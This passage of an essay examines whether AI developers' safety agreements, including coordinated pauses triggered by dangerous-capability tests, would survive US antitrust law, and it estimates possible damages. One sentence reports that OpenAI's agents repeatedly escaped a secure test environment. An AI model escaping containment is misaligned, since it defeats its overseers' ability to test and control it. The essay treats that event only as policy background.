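O'Keefe suggests that a professional body similar to the American Medical Association could go further than a shared test, without triggering the per se rule, by adopting an ethics rule that forbids its members to build unsafe AI. The Supreme Court said in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) that a restraint might deserve different treatment when a profession adopts it. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court required a full analysis of dentists' limits on advertising low prices, partly because patients cannot easily judge dental work and misleading advertisements could make it even harder.

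O'Keefe uses these cases to derive three conditions that a rule must meet for courts to judge it under the rule of reason. A professional body must adopt it, it must not directly affect price or the level of output, and it must be meant to correct a market failure. An AI code might qualify because engineers know much more than their customers about whether a model is safe. Engineering codes already forbid members to approve unsafe plans, and O'Keefe knows of no antitrust challenge to such a rule apart from the 1978 case about competitive bidding. O'Keefe claims only that the argument is "colorable", meaning that a court could take it seriously.

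The condition about output is the hardest to meet. O'Keefe argues that refusing to make a defective product differs from making less of a good one to raise its price. This argument works fairly well for a rule against releasing a model that helps people make nerve agents, but not for a rule against improving models too quickly, because developing a model sooner does not in itself make it defective.

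Companies, not individual engineers, also decide which models to train. If four employers wrote the code, a court would probably treat it as an agreement among them. O'Keefe wrote in 2021 that the engineers arguably had no financial interest in such a rule, but their employers could now profit from a slowdown.

Even if the argument succeeded, the developers could still lose. O'Keefe relies on *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, in which chiropractors challenged a medical ethics rule that discouraged doctors from working with them. A federal appeals court decided in 1983 that the ethics rule should not be condemned automatically. The association then lost under the rule of reason, and the same court upheld the decision in 1990.

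### One auditor and a pause for everyone

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed the most developed pausing scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), and Felstead has analysed how antitrust law would treat it. The scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, for example because it can plan an attack on a power grid, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

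A developer can carry out the first part alone. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline in Fortune. The antitrust problem arises when one developer's failed test requires its rivals to stop.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, without promising anything. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in that, but nothing would stop a developer from ignoring the pressure. Developers could sign a contract with one another to pause, which Felstead thinks carries a "considerable risk" of per se condemnation. The government could require the pauses by law, which would solve the antitrust problem. Or each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause when the auditor reports a dangerous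 result, even one from another company's model.

Using an auditor makes the agreement less obvious, but a court could still find one. Each developer would probably sign only because its rivals were signing too, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from similar facts in the film distributors' case. Felstead writes that one firm's failed evaluation "suppresses another firm's output". He still considers this version more defensible than a direct contract, because an independent auditor applying objective tests could not easily trigger a pause just to help one developer catch up with another. He also asks whether the auditor might count as a standards body under the federal research statute, which would guarantee review under the rule of reason.

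A narrower contract would probably carry less antitrust risk. If each developer promised to pause only when its own model failed, no company's output would depend on a rival's test. A plaintiff would still ask why four competitors had signed such similar contracts at once. The narrower contract would also defeat much of the scheme's purpose, because a rival could overtake a developer that paused to fix its model.

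Public moral statements would do the most harm here, because the companies would be denying that they had an agreement. A plaintiff could use executives' calls for a joint slowdown to explain why the contracts matched, much as Judge Kernodle used the asset managers' "shared moral imperative". The subscribers suing the AI companies already argue this way. According to Huamani, they cite the July employee statement as a sign that the alleged coordination began months before Amodei's essay, although the employees had asked the government to act.

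### A joint pause or a capability cap

The developers could hardly deny that a signed pause was an agreement, so they would have to argue about which rule applied. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to use the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement. The developers would say that no court has ruled on a pause triggered by tests for catastrophic dangers. The plaintiffs would answer that courts have ruled on many agreements to limit output, and that only the justification is new. The plaintiffs would probably win that argument if the pause were open-ended. A short pause that follows a specific failed test has a better chance of avoiding the per se rule, but still not a good one.

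Antitrust authorities have challenged agreements that limit quality, so the developers would get only limited help from arguing that a capability cap restricts quality alone and lets them sell as many subscriptions as they like. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to slow the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Neither case depended on an agreement about the price or number of cars. Unlike the carmakers, who were holding back an improvement that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back a danger, but an American court might refuse to consider that difference.

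### What a six-month pause could cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers pause for six months. They have 20 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that the pause made the service worth 5% less. The subscribers paid $2.4 billion during the pause, so they lost $120 million, or $6 each. The court triples the total loss to $360 million. Business customers, who often pay by usage, could bring further claims.

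The award would not ruin a large developer, but joint liability gives each one a strong reason to settle early. Suppose the developers have a 50% chance of losing at trial, and those that haven't settled would split the award equally.

| What has happened | Developers left | Award if they lose | Average expected cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has settled | 4 | $360 million | $45 million |
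| One settles for $20 million | 3 | $340 million | $57 million |
| Another settles for $30 million | 2 | $310 million | $78 million |
| Another settles for $40 million | 1 | $270 million | $135 million |

The developer that holds out now expects to pay three times what it expected at the start, although the evidence has not changed. Vanguard's settlement with the states fits this pattern. The company said the deal let it put "this distraction behind us", according to Claims Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). Regulators can be even more generous to the first company to confess. Daimler paid no fine in the European diesel case because it had revealed the cartel, and the Justice Department offers similar leniency in criminal cases. Defendants can discourage early settlements by agreeing how to divide any award, but they have to do so before one of them settles.

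A developer could reduce its liability by leaving the pause. If it left after two months, it might be liable only for that period's losses, which come to $120 million after trebling. It would also be training new models while its rivals remained paused. A bank that left its climate alliance escaped some legal and political pressure, but it did not gain a technical lead over the banks that stayed.

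These figures could greatly overstate what customers would receive. Hua and Belfield cite a British suit that sought £14 billion from Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers. The suit later settled for £200 million.

### Two objections to the comparison

Supporters of an AI agreement could object that the climate alliances had a political problem that AI developers do not share. Politicians from both parties worry about AI-designed weapons, so an agreement limited to that danger would be hard to portray as partisan. The exemption bill's sponsors are good evidence for this view.

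But politicians who agree that AI is dangerous may still not want a few companies to manage the danger among themselves. Senator Hawley and the FTC's chair have both objected to that. Support from both parties can also disappear once a policy starts to cost money. Climate policy once had some support from both parties, and John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, campaigned on a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Bipartisan support also does not stop private lawsuits like the one the four subscribers filed.

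A more promising objection is that safety is part of what customers buy. A company that lets a model handle its accounts wants one that won't leak them. Hua and Belfield call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" and point to the commercial harm to companies that fall short. An agreement that makes models safer may therefore improve the product, and a court can count that as a benefit.

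Customers who value safety can already reward the developer that offers the most of it, so a court would ask why the developers need to agree. The developers could answer that buyers do not pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. But O'Keefe warns that, under *California Dental*, the agreement's benefits must reach customers and not just the general public.

The subscribers are also members of the public. Suppose the six-month pause lowered each subscriber's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in 100,000. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value federal agencies use in assessing safety rules, each subscriber gains $100 and loses $6. This is the developers' best economic argument, because the same people receive the benefit and bear the cost. Felstead thinks a court might look "more charitably" on monitored pauses because the risks are catastrophic.

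But nobody can prove the figure of one in 100,000, and the engineers could have made the same argument in 1978, since their clients also used the bridges. The argument about quality is much stronger for a common test, because customers could compare models they cannot inspect and developers would still compete for the best score.
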